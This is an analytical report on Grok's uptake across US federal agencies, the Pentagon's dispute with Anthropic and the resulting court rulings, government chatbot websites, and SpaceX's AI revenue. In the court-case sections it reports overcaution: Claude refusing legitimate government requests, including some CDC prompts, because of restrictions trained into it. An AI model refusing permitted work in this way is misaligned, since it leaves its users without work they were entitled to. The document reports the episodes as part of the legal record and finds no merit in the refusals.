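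The Pentagon does not appear to have published figures for each model since then. User counts would need careful interpretation, because the department's news story presents the three chatbots as a way to get a first, second and third opinion. Someone who works in Gemini all day and once pastes a question into Grok could count as a user of both. The number of questions people ask each model, or the number of people who return every week, would be more informative.

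Grok use at the Pentagon could still grow quickly. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, blamed the early figure of 80,000 on confusion about where to find the tool and what the rules were, according to The Next Web. Usage surged once Gemini became available on the department's unclassified networks. Easy access and clear permission evidently matter a lot, and Grok now has both. But Gemini had a nearly nine-month head start, in which staff could build up habits and saved work.

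The version of Grok on GenAI.mil is called Grok for Government and comes from Starshield AI, a SpaceX brand. According to DefenseScoop, users can choose between fast and more careful reasoning, set up workspaces for long projects, and use reusable "playbooks" that store an office's way of doing a task. ChatGPT's military version has similar features, including projects and customized chatbots. Both are cleared for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest level for sensitive unclassified data. Grok can therefore be used for ordinary office work at the Pentagon without a finished FedRAMP review, although the lack of one may be an obstacle elsewhere.

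### Classified networks

xAI agreed on February 23, 2026 to let the military use Grok on classified systems for "all lawful uses". In May, it became one of seven companies with agreements to deploy on the Pentagon's classified networks. The others included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

The Pentagon has permitted Grok on classified networks, the most serious government work for which anyone has accepted it. This counts against the idea that Washington has simply rejected the product, but it does not show that anyone there uses Grok. An analyst with access to several models may never choose it, and outsiders are unlikely to find out, since the Pentagon has good reasons not to publish what people do on those networks.

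The agreement also had a condition unrelated to quality. On January 9, Hegseth had instructed the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Companies had to accept the clause to remain under consideration, and xAI did. Its place on the classified networks shows that it was willing to meet the Pentagon's terms and that the Pentagon wanted several suppliers, but is weaker evidence of how Grok compares with the other models.

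### The view from DARPA

Reuters' only evidence about what military staff prefer comes from one Pentagon source. Reuters reported that people at DARPA, the Pentagon's research arm, used Gemini for engineering analysis and preferred Claude for coding, writing and research. They also used OpenAI's models, but generally not Grok. The more sophisticated engineering groups chose between Claude and Gemini.

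That account is fairly specific, and someone repeating gossip would be less likely to know which model engineers used for which task. The praise for Claude also matches Hegseth's remark to Anthropic in February about the model's "exquisite capabilities", according to an account of the meeting that the government did not dispute.

Grok's late arrival on GenAI.mil can't fully explain the result. DARPA's staff used Claude, which was never on the site, so they evidently had other ways to get a model they wanted. xAI had also held a Pentagon contract since the previous July. If DARPA's engineers had been keen on Grok, they could probably have found a way to try it.

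The source's broader claim, that many Pentagon staff preferred competitors' tools, deserves much less weight because it comes from one person. A logistics officer who wants a memo shortened may not notice any difference between Grok and Gemini. Grok was also not yet convenient for most of the department to use when he spoke, and SpaceX has since released a newer version. His account is good evidence about DARPA in the spring of 2026, but not about the Pentagon in December.

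### Use at the top and questions from Congress

President Trump reportedly consulted Grok on a military decision. According to press reports that two members of Congress cited in October 2026, he spent hours talking to Grok during an Oval Office meeting with Musk in December 2025. He reportedly asked it how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro.

Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House judiciary and oversight committees, asked the White House for a closed-door briefing by November 11 on its AI contracts, its security safeguards and whether it was preserving AI conversations, which they argued are presidential records. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* that they objected to Grok in particular, calling it a "Musk-designed, Hitler-friendly chatbot"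 and saying Americans had a right to know if the president relied on it.

The two lawmakers' letter also cited, as examples of AI misuse, an American strike on an Iranian elementary school that killed 123 children and an incident in which the military prepared to intercept a ship it had misidentified. In Wilkinson's account, neither example involves Grok, and the lawmakers used the word "if" when writing about the school. Their request for records is still reasonable, because nobody outside the government can check what role a chatbot played.

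Senator Warren's earlier letter to Hegseth was about Grok's sexualized images. Raskin and Garcia added a concern about accountability, because a president who takes advice from a chatbot may leave no record of it.

The Oval Office story is weak evidence of adoption because it describes only one session, with Grok's owner in the room. But it does show that even a very consequential use of the chatbot can be missing from the inventory.

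### The dispute with Anthropic

Claude was at first much better established in the military than Grok. Defense and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The Pentagon's security agency had granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision.

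The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's terms on practical grounds, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that a mistake could be grave. The company also believed that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address. Amodei said that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it couldn't accept the terms.

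The Pentagon objected to a private company deciding which lawful orders its software would carry out. It said it did not intend to use Claude for the two prohibited purposes, but would accept only the limits set by US law. According to Michael, who led the negotiations, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. An officer in the middle of an operation would have good reason to dislike that arrangement. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an actual operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

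Both positions are defensible. A manufacturer may know better than its customer what its product can't safely do, and an elected government has a strong claim to decide how its military fights. There would have been little to argue about if the Pentagon had only switched to another supplier.

On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply the government, to get Claude without restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products immediately, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

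The formal designation followed on March 3. It was based on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that the department would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". On the morning of March 4 he emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts

Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, because the Pentagon had used two different laws. The results conflict.

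In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended all the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it in public, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which is an adversary who might sabotage a system. Once the Pentagon had installed a model, Anthropic couldn't change it, switch it off or see what people typed. By then the government was worried instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version. Judge Lin thought this implausible because officials had still been trying to sign a contract with the company.

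The government won on some points. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for five agencies, including HHS and Veterans Affairs, because the record did not show they had taken final action. She also accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the administration, defended the Pentagon's case the next day in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer (2026) agreed with Lin that courts should be able to review national security decisions, but argued that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses" of its product.

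The other case, in the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, concerned a 2018 supply chain security law. On April 8 the judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. MeriTalk reported that they weighed possible financial harm to one company against having judges manage military technology in wartime, and sided with the government. At the hearing in May, one of the three judges, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The other two, both Trump appointees, stressed that AI models are unpredictable.

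Those two formed the majority on September 25, with Henderson dissenting. Stanciuc (2026) gives their reasoning in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. They noted that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They held that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation. They also concluded that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object.

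The courts applied different laws, but they also saw the facts differently. Lin treated the restrictions as contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce, while the majority focused on what the company trains into the model. Both can be true, since a model can refuse a request without anyone at Anthropic knowing. Lin's order describes such a case at the CDC, where the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts until the company helped fix the problem. Refusing legitimate work is a good reason to replace a model but a much weaker reason to treat its maker like a saboteur. Lin's position on that point is more persuasive, at least on the evidence the government produced in her court.

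Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November, and the court does not appear to have answered the petition by early December 2026.

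For now, the Pentagon's March 2026 designation under the 2018 law bars Claude from the department and from its contractors' defense work, but civilian agencies may use it. The administration is divided. In early September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signaled that relations with Anthropic were improving (Reuters, *Anthropic Back in Trump’s Favour, Says US Commerce Chief*, 2026). At about the same time, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist (Curi, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, 2026).

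### What the 26 mentions of Claude record

Reuters' 26 mentions of Claude describe 2025, before any of this happened, so they don't show who was using Claude when Reuters published in May. The article's statement that the administration has since blacklisted Claude was only partly true by then. Lin had suspended the government-wide order two months earlier, and only the Pentagon's designation under the 2018 law was still in force.

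The count of 26 also looks low for 2025 itself. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reviewed the disclosures of 20 agencies in March 2026 and found that roughly half mentioned Claude or Anthropic, almost certainly an undercount by its own account. About 100 Treasury engineers wrote code with Anthropic's products, but the department's inventory did not mention Claude. Agencies could also get Claude through Amazon, Google or Palantir and list only that company. Veterans Affairs, for example, attributed a tool for investigating security incidents to Andesite AI, though it noted that the tool ran on Claude.

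Some of the mentions describe very little use. NASA listed a pilot chatbot at one center and a planned one at another, and OPM was just starting to introduce Claude. Grok's entries also describe very little use, and Grok could be listed under fewer resellers' names, so the real gap between Claude and Grok in 2025 was probably wider than 26 to 3.

### Whether Grok gained from Claude's removal

Trump's order gave Grok an unusual opening, because agencies across the government had to drop a competitor, Anthropic's Claude, within days. GSA took Claude off USAi, OPM blocked it, and Homeland Security's leaders told staff to put it behind a firewall. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees Livermore, ordered a pause in work that used Anthropic's AI. Livermore was already piloting Grok, so it was perhaps the best placed to switch.

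Most of the known replacements for Claude came from companies other than xAI. HHS and Treasury turned to OpenAI's and Google's tools, and a Treasury spokesman said the department's move had "proceeded easily". Treasury was only testing Grok. The State Department replaced Claude with ChatGPT in StateChat, which could run on several models, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Claude models are no longer available*. OPM added Grok that week but said Claude's removal was not the reason.

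The simplest explanation is that these agencies already had ChatGPT or Gemini. People who lose one chatbot will switch to another they already have, and few agencies had Grok. Agencies also had little time to switch to Grok, because Lin's injunction came 27 days after Trump's order. By August, FedScoop was describing millions of federal employees who had been using ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude under the GSA's discount deals, but it did not mention Grok.

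Some evidence points the other way. Wilkinson wrote in late October that Grok "continues to gain steam" in the government, although it had struggled to win over workers in some places. Her examples were Agriculture's sponsorship and the use at HHS, Treasury and OPM. All of these were public by mid-April, so they show that Grok had a foothold in the spring but not that it has grown since then.

Grok probably gained more at the Pentagon. Claude was supposed to join GenAI.mil alongside it, but staff there now choose among three chatbots instead of four. The dispute also favored suppliers willing to accept any lawful use, and xAI had agreed to that for classified systems four days before Trump's order. OpenAI also benefited, perhaps more than xAI. It announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

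A victory for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit would remove the label, but the Pentagon could keep buying from xAI, OpenAI and Google, which Anthropic offered to help it do.

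## RealFood.gov and America.gov: Grok on public government websites

In most of the cases so far, federal employees used Grok. Two government websites have also made it available to the public. RealFood.gov, a nutrition site that HHS promotes, began sending visitors to Grok in February 2026. America.gov, which the White House launched in September 2026 as a single entrance to federal services, runs partly on Grok. Both sites started using Grok too late to appear in the 2025 records, and either could have brought it more users than all the uses in those records combined.

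### How the RealFood.gov link worked

RealFood.gov went online in January 2026 alongside the government's new dietary guidelines. The following month, a Super Bowl ad starring Mike Tyson and paid for by the nonprofit MAHA Center promoted the site, according to EMARKETER's *New gov’t nutrition hub promotes Grok as tool for food advice*. Grok was given a prominent place on the site over Super Bowl weekend, under the line "Use Grok to get real answers about real food", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump’s nutrition website directs users to Elon Musk’s Grok* (2026).

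The page had a box for questions, and anything a visitor typed there led to Grok, not a government chatbot, according to 404 Media's *RFK Jr's Nutrition Chatbot Recommends Best Foods to Insert Into Your Rectum*. On grok.com, visitors could ask only a few questions before they had to sign up. At busy times, they saw a suggestion to sign up for priority instead of an answer. Grok had a free plan and paid plans that cost up to $300 a month.

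These were xAI's ordinary consumer terms, which also covered privacy. xAI trains its models on what people type unless they use a private mode or turn training off, and both options require an account. A parent who asked about a child's diet without an account therefore could not keep the question out of xAI's training data.

On February 9, Nextgov/FCW sent the administration questions about the link. The site then changed "Grok" to "AI" but still linked to grok.com. If anything, this made the page worse, because it no longer named the product visitors were about to use.

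A White House official replied that people could use any AI model they liked, and that the one on the site was "the publicly available version of Grok, which is also an approved government tool". Grok was approved in the sense that GSA was selling it, but its FedRAMP review was apparently not in process until April. The site also used the consumer version, not the one xAI sells to agencies. The official said other tools were available on USAi, which the public can't use.

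The White House, HHS and the Department of Agriculture did not answer when asked whether there was a contract, why the site used Grok or what safeguards it had. A link doesn't need a contract, so there may not have been one. In that case the government paid nothing and xAI got free advertising. Donald Moynihan, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, said the arrangement "trades on public trust in the government" to win Musk more users. That seems fair, since visitors soon had to sign up. Emily Peterson-Cassin of the advocacy group Demand Progress said families should not have to "subscribe to Elon Musk" for nutrition answers. That goes a little too far, since the free plan was enough for most such questions.

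The White House's National Design Studio built the site. Trump created the studio and the post of chief design officer in August 2025 to improve the look and usability of government services, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). Joe Gebbia, a co-founder of Airbnb, leads the studio. He and Edward Coristine, who posted that Sunday about giving RealFood.gov a "mini-makeover", had both been associated with DOGE. DOGE had already promoted Grok at Homeland Security, so it would not be surprising if people who came from it picked Musk's chatbot, but nobody has said who made the choice or why. When Nextgov/FCW asked Grok, it suggested ideological fit and Musk's ties to the administration, but this was a guess because Grok had no inside knowledge of the decision.

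### What visitors got from it

Reporters deliberately prompted Grok's most embarrassing answers. 404 Media asked for the best foods to insert into one's rectum and the most nutrient-dense part of the human body to eat, and Grok answered both questions. Few families would ask either, but a chatbot built for nutrition advice would normally decline to answer them.

A more serious problem arose with ordinary questions. *RFK Jr. Says Americans Need More Protein. His Grok-Powered Food Website Disagrees* (Mullin, 2026), published in Wired, reported that some of Grok's nutrition advice contradicted the guidelines the site was meant to promote. Grok may have been right on the science, but a visitor who read the guidelines and then asked Grok could get two conflicting answers under what looked like one official heading, with no indication of which the government stood behind.

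AI could still be useful for this kind of site. STAT News' *We tested the government’s official new AI nutrition tool* quotes one interviewee who saw promise in AI as a convenient, cheap source of tailored nutrition advice. HHS could have come closer to providing that with a chatbot that drew its answers from the guidelines, roughly as America.gov would later work.

The administration kept the link after the first complaints and does not appear to have announced its removal since. The National Design Studio lists Real Food among the selected work on its website.

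### Whether HHS had to report it

HHS left RealFood.gov out of its 2025 inventory. The reporting rules allowed this because Grok appeared on the site about seven weeks after agencies' submissions were due at OMB. HHS could have added it later, as OPM did in March with its own use of Grok, but OMB encouraged such updates and did not require them.

It is less clear whether the use belongs in the 2026 inventory. HHS could argue that it had only linked to a company's website, and that the visitors, not the department, were using AI. But OMB's definition covers AI that an agency uses to benefit the public, even if the agency buys nothing. The site also invited people to put their questions to AI, and Kyle Diamantas, who runs the FDA's food program, publicly advertised the feature as "AI integration", according to STAT News. After promoting an AI tool to parents, the department would find it hard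 to justify leaving the tool out of its report to OMB.

The use could still go unrecorded. The White House studio built the site and HHS promoted it, so each might expect the other to report the use. If HHS dropped the link before the next inventory, it could not list the use as retired, because it had never reported it.

### America.gov

Trump launched America.gov by executive order on September 29, 2026. The National Design Studio built the site, and GSA runs it. Visitors type or speak a question, such as how to replace a Social Security card, and get an answer based on about 29,000 government websites, with links to the official pages. They don't need an account and can attach files, according to *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026). The site declines some requests for financial, tax or legal advice.

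Gebbia told The Wall Street Journal and CNBC that America.gov uses both Grok and Google's Gemini. His statement is good evidence because his team built the site. Google has confirmed its own part (Kelly, 2026, *Google is a technology partner for the launch of America.gov*). The site does not prominently name either model.

Musk joined in the announcement by reposting someone else's message, which cited Gebbia and accurately said that Grok was "helping power" the site. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok is now powering America.gov, the U.S. government's new AI hub* (2026) overstated Grok's role, calling it "the engine behind America.gov" and leaving out Gemini. The article is also unreliable on the business side, since it discussed xAI's "private-market valuation" more than three months after SpaceX went public.

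It is unclear from these statements how America.gov divides the work between the two models. Each might answer a share of the questions, or one might search for the right pages while the other writes the answer. Grok might also be a backup for when Gemini is unavailable, in which case it could be "helping power" the site while answering very few questions. Without these details, it is impossible to say how much of America.gov counts as use of Grok.

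The people running the site control much of what visitors see, whichever model writes the answers. On the first day, the Associated Press asked about the 2020 election, and the chatbot replied that official sources showed no widespread fraud that changed the outcome. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that the site began refusing "political questions" while Trump was still speaking at the launch. The chatbot still debunked some of his other claims, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). Someone had most likely added an instruction or a filter in a hurry. The site also has a planned joke in which a visitor who types "play Minecraft" gets a bureaucratic rewrite of the poem that ends the game.

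This control makes Grok safer on America.gov than it was on RealFood.gov. GSA's own AI team had warned about Grok in "unguarded configurations", and RealFood.gov sent people to the consumer product with only xAI's safeguards. On America.gov, answers must come from official pages, and the operators can block a whole subject within hours. The same power lets an administration suppress accurate answers it finds awkward, which is a risk with any model.

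### The contract and the number of users

The administration does not appear to have said which contract covers Grok on America.gov. A separate agreement with usage-based charges seems more likely than the 42-cent deal, even though GSA negotiated that deal and runs the site. GSA announced the deal as a way to give federal agencies access to Grok, and its catalog describes a price that covers an agency's employees. Answering questions from the whole country is a different use and could cost xAI a good deal in computing, though xAI might accept a loss in return for the publicity.

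The terms will matter more in early 2027, when the site is supposed to start handling forms, applications and renewals, because applications contain far more personal information than a question about how to renew a passport. The 42-cent offer expires that March, and Grok's FedRAMP review may well be unfinished by then. Under the executive order, the site may not create "a centralized Federal system of records" on Americans. This rule limits what the government may compile, but it does not cover what an AI company may do with the text it processes.

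There is no published count of users either. The figure of 100 million people comes from Google, which used it in Kelly's post on launch day, before the site could have had nearly that many visitors. Three weeks later Karen Dahut, who heads Google's public sector business, spoke of "leveraging Gemini to help more than 100 million people" (Will, 2026, *Google launches Gemini for government services as new ‘agentic solution’*). The figure is probably the number of people Google hopes the site will serve. At the same event, GSA's head, Ed Forst, called America.gov his "moonshot" and said that "if we get it right", people would do more with the government, but he gave no traffic figures in Will's account.

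The site could still become very large. Trump's order gives OMB 90 days, until December 28, to tell agencies how to connect their online services. The order covers services with more than 100,000 users a year, except tax filing and those run by the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, Stan reports.

### The personnel office's data chatbot

America.gov may soon use an OpenAI model as well as Gemini and Grok. OPM released its Federal Workforce Data Chat, or FWD Chat, as a public test on October 7 and plans to integrate it into the site. FWD Chat queries OPM's employment records, while America.gov summarizes web pages.

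FWD Chat can't yet combine data from different tables, and it leaves out some of the figures on OPM's data website, such as those on administrative leave. Bernhard Kluger, an OPM official under President Obama, told FedScoop that FWD Chat could not answer a question about how many probationary employees the government had fired in 2025. Early reactions were otherwise good. Abigail Haddad, a data scientist who took part in the testing, got a better result when she repeated an earlier query after the release.

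OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, has not publicly explained how the integration would work. America.gov might pass questions about the federal workforce to FWD Chat and display the answers, or only link to the chatbot. If it passes questions on, visitors would be using OpenAI's technology without leaving a site that Gebbia describes as running on Grok and Gemini. Other agencies could add chatbots built on other models, so Grok's share of the answers could shrink even as the site grows.

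### What public websites add to the count

Neither site affects the 2025 count, because neither was using Grok that year. America.gov belongs in the 2026 inventory, but GSA would probably describe it in a single row. If GSA names both suppliers, Google and xAI will each get one vendor mention, even if millions of people use the site. The Election Assistance Commission's small trial of Grok also gave xAI at least one mention.

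The same White House team built both sites, so even if they reach many people, they are better evidence of that team's preferences than of demand for Grok across the government. People who visit America.gov to replace a Social Security card haven't chosen a chatbot, and most won't know which one answered them. In February 2026, while RealFood.gov was sending the public to Grok, HHS's own employees had ChatGPT and Claude.

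## SpaceX and corporate customers: what federal use can predict

At 42 cents per agency, xAI could not earn much from the government. Reuters treated agencies' choices as a forecast of what companies would do at full price, and so of how fast SpaceX's AI business could grow. The headline makes this point more confidently than the article, which only questions, based on the data, whether Grok can take customers from Claude or ChatGPT.

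In May 2026 SpaceX expected to go public at a valuation of about $1.75 trillion and hoped to raise around $75 billion, according to the Oman Observer. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026), published the same day as Reuters' count, reported that SpaceX was selling itself to investors largely as an AI company. Gizmodo's *MechaHitler Is SpaceX's Problem Now* went further than Reuters and argued that much of SpaceX's growth would depend on large government contracts and corporate customers, neither of which looked likely so far. But SpaceX already has large government contracts for its rockets, which don't depend on whether federal agencies use Grok.

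### What SpaceX told investors

Reuters wrote that SpaceX put the market for AI for large organizations at $26.5 trillion. But in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the securities regulator on June 1, SpaceX used that figure for all of AI, including private subscriptions and online advertising. It put the part for businesses, which it calls "enterprise applications", at $22.7 trillion.

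| Part of the AI market | SpaceX's estimate | How SpaceX arrived at it |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise applications | $22.7 trillion | An outside estimate of the whole digital economy in 2026 |
| AI infrastructure | $2.4 trillion | Forecast data center demand in 2030, priced at chip rental rates |
| Consumer subscriptions | $760 billion | About 5.5 billion people aged 10 and over, at an average of $12 a month |
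| Digital advertising | $600 billion | Worldwide spending in 2025 |

The $22.7 trillion figure comes from the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body. It covers all economic activity that digital technology makes possible or significantly improves, including cloud services, internet connections, devices, cybersecurity and robots. AI is one of eight categories. SpaceX used the whole amount as its market for business AI, reasoning that AI will reshape the digital economy. This is a very generous estimate, because it includes purchases of products such as laptops and routers, which Grok does not compete with. SpaceX also wrote that its estimates exclude China and Russia, but it appears to have used the organization's total without subtracting anything.

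Even a careful estimate of this kind would be an upper limit, because a total addressable market is the revenue a company would have if it captured an entire market, and nobody expects SpaceX to do that. The company warned in the same filing that its market estimates might prove inaccurate and that the strategy of its AI business was "still developing". Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX conquered the stars, now eyes bigger opportunity in AI* (2026) had already reported the overall total in April, from a version of the filing.

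SpaceX wrote much less about the government as a customer for AI. Seven of the 12 growth strategies in the filing concern AI, and one of the seven is to "Deepen enterprise and government adoption". Under that heading, SpaceX said that its business subscriptions and xAI Gov, its version of Grok for government customers, would let it grow as companies and governments adopted more AI. It planned to support its business products with a specialized sales force and engineers who work inside a customer's organization. It estimated the government market for satellite communications at $5 billion but gave no separate estimate of the government market for AI. SpaceX thus presented agencies and companies as much the same kind of customer, which gives Reuters some justification for using one as a guide to the other.

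The AI business, which includes the social network X, had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. According to *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026), much of that year's growth came from subscriptions to X and Grok, which added $365 million, along with $116 million from advertising and $88 million from data licensing. The subscription figure doesn't separate X from Grok, or companies from private users.

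SpaceX counted 117 million monthly users of its AI features in March 2026, up from 89 million three months earlier. The count includes people who used Grok inside X, so it mostly reflects consumer use. With that many users, lack of awareness does not explain Grok's weakness in offices.

### What Netskope measured

Reuters' direct evidence about companies came from Netskope, which compiles its statistics from aggregated, anonymized records of activity on its monitoring platform. The sample therefore consists of Netskope's customers, who number in the thousands.

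Netskope's first figures on Grok, in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, show a short burst of interest after xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025. Before the release, only 2.6% of organizations had anyone using the chatbot. Use peaked in March at 5 of every 1,000 users in the average organization and fell below 4 by the end of May. It was down to 2 in the updated figures that Netskope gave Reuters a year later. Grok users spent less than half as much time with it as ChatGPT users spent with ChatGPT. Ray Canzanese, a Netskope executive, concluded that Grok "is just not going to enter the mainstream for corporate America".

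The gap with ChatGPT was already very large in 2025:

| Netskope's figures, spring 2025 | Grok | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations with any use | 23% | 82% |
| Share of users in the average organization | Under 0.4% | 8.1% |

ChatGPT's 8.1% covers only organizations where someone used it. If Grok's figure is calculated the same way and the organizations are similar in size, ChatGPT had roughly 70 times as many users across Netskope's customers.

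Grok's decline also came as office workers were using more AI. In Netskope's *An AI Reality Check*, the share of employees who used at least one AI application each week rose from 19% to 44% in a year, though the dates may not match those of the Grok figures exactly.

In another 2025 report, Netskope placed Grok among the ten most-used AI applications for the first time, which seems to conflict with the other figures. But the ranking apparently counts organizations with any users at all, so an application can rank high if a few curious people try it in each of many companies. The other figures suggest this happened with Grok.

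The companies in the sample pay to monitor their employees' internet use, so they are probably more cautious than most. At the end of May 2025, 29% of the organizations were blocking Grok outright, and at least 61% had milder restrictions, such as letting only some employees use it. Netskope thought blocking might be holding down Grok's numbers. It also advises customers to block new AI applications until they have reviewed them, and it sells the tools for doing so. Netskope's own advice may therefore account for some of the low use.

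Netskope also counts people rather than purchases, so an employee who opens the free version of Grok could count the same as one with a paid license. If a company built a telephone assistant on Grok, thousands of callers might use the model without adding to Netskope's total. It is also unclear whether the figures include people who use Grok inside X.

Even so, the choice of sample can't easily explain a fall from 5 to 2, because Netskope's customers were presumably cautious in both years. The data are good evidence that few office workers open Grok, but weaker evidence about what their employers might buy.

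### Whether agencies predict companies

Vineet Jain, the software executive who called the government's reluctance a "canary in the coal mine", expected it to affect sales directly. He told Reuters that doubts about Grok's security would be a "red flag" for some corporate buyers. He said that without the government's endorsement, the $1.75 trillion valuation looked "less like a floor and more like a high ceiling". His company sells to businesses, so he should know what corporate buyers ask about, but it may also compete with SpaceX for those buyers.

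Jain is right only if companies care what federal agencies think. Some probably do. A bank or a defense contractor might treat federal certification as a convenient sign that somebody has checked a product. But the need for FedRAMP approval and a 43-day government shutdown just after Grok went on sale held it back in Washington, and neither would have affected most businesses, such as an advertising firm buying a chatbot.

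Politics is harder to weigh, because it mostly helped Grok. DOGE promoted the chatbot, and the White House wanted it back on GSA's schedule. Few companies face such powerful pressure to use Grok, so the low federal count looks like a worse sign for SpaceX's corporate sales. But Musk's role in the government may also have put off some federal employees who would have judged Grok on its merits in another job.

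Existing suppliers have an advantage with companies as well as with agencies. Netskope found that the ten most popular AI applications in companies had each succeeded in at least one of three ways. ChatGPT was first. Microsoft and Google had built Copilot and Gemini into software that companies already used. Others, such as Claude for coding and Grammarly for writing, solved a particular problem. The federal inventory shows a similar pattern, with Copilot in the lead and a modest following for Claude. Grok had none of these advantages in 2025. The advantages are the best reason to expect agencies and companies to behave alike, even if companies ignore what the government does.

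But a small federal count can badly understate a company's business prospects. Agencies named Claude only 26 times in the 2025 records that Reuters counted, about a ninth of the total for OpenAI-based technology. In May 2026, the month Reuters published that figure, Claude's maker, Anthropic, agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. Investors' money may have covered some of that, but Anthropic is unlikely to have signed without expecting a great deal of demand.

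The federal count therefore adds only a little to what Netskope measured directly. A very different group of workplaces also made little use of Grok, so Netskope's result is less likely to be a quirk of its own customers.

### The share sale and the revenue that followed

SpaceX went public in June at $1.77 trillion, slightly above the valuation that Jain had called a high ceiling. Reuters' article evidently did not deter investors. But the price is weak evidence of their view of Grok, because they were also investing in the rockets and Starlink, the satellite internet service.

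Revenue from AI then grew enormously, as the company's quarterly results show:

| Quarter | AI revenue |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $813 million |
| First quarter of 2026 | $818 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $2.56 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $7.56 billion |

Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that the latest figure beat analysts' expectations by more than $1 billion and put AI ahead of Starlink. Taken at face value, the figure means the headline about SpaceX's growth story is wrong.

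The timing suggests otherwise. SpaceX's AI revenue was almost the same in the first quarter of 2026 as six months earlier, a period that covers most of the first half year that Grok was offered to federal agencies. It rose sharply in the second quarter, when Anthropic began paying to use SpaceX's data centers. At the full rate, Anthropic pays $3.75 billion a quarter, about half of SpaceX's AI revenue in the third quarter. Google also leases computing capacity from SpaceX.

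This income is not evidence that anyone uses Grok. Anthropic rents the machines for its own models, so a company that picks Claude over Grok may indirectly be helping SpaceX's results. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* says the deal shows that the data centers are valuable "independent of the AI models running on it". Morningstar also described the capacity as dormant before the deal, which would fit weak demand for Grok. But SpaceX may simply have built ahead of its needs, and it told investors that it had enough capacity left for its own models. The income could also end before the agreement expires in May 2029, because after the first three months either side can cancel with 90 days' notice.

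SpaceX has not broken down its AI revenue by type of customer. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) gives the only split, with $538 million from advertising and $7.02 billion from "solutions and infrastructure". Without Anthropic's payments, the second category would be about $3.3 billion. That remainder must include Google and any other cloud customers, subscriptions to X and Grok, data licensing and the coding tool Cursor, which SpaceX had recently bought. SpaceX credited the growth mainly to new cloud agreements, Cursor and greater adoption of Grok. Grok's place at the end of that list may mean it contributed least, but no public figure shows how much companies paid for it.

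Cursor could still change Grok's position in companies. SpaceX told investors that working with Cursor could bring its models more directly into programmers' daily work. A company might then use Grok because its programmers like Cursor, much as agencies use OpenAI's models because they have Microsoft's office software. Netskope could easily miss this use if it counts only people who open the chatbot. Cursor's sales don't show that businesses have chosen Grok, because Cursor had its own customers before the purchase.

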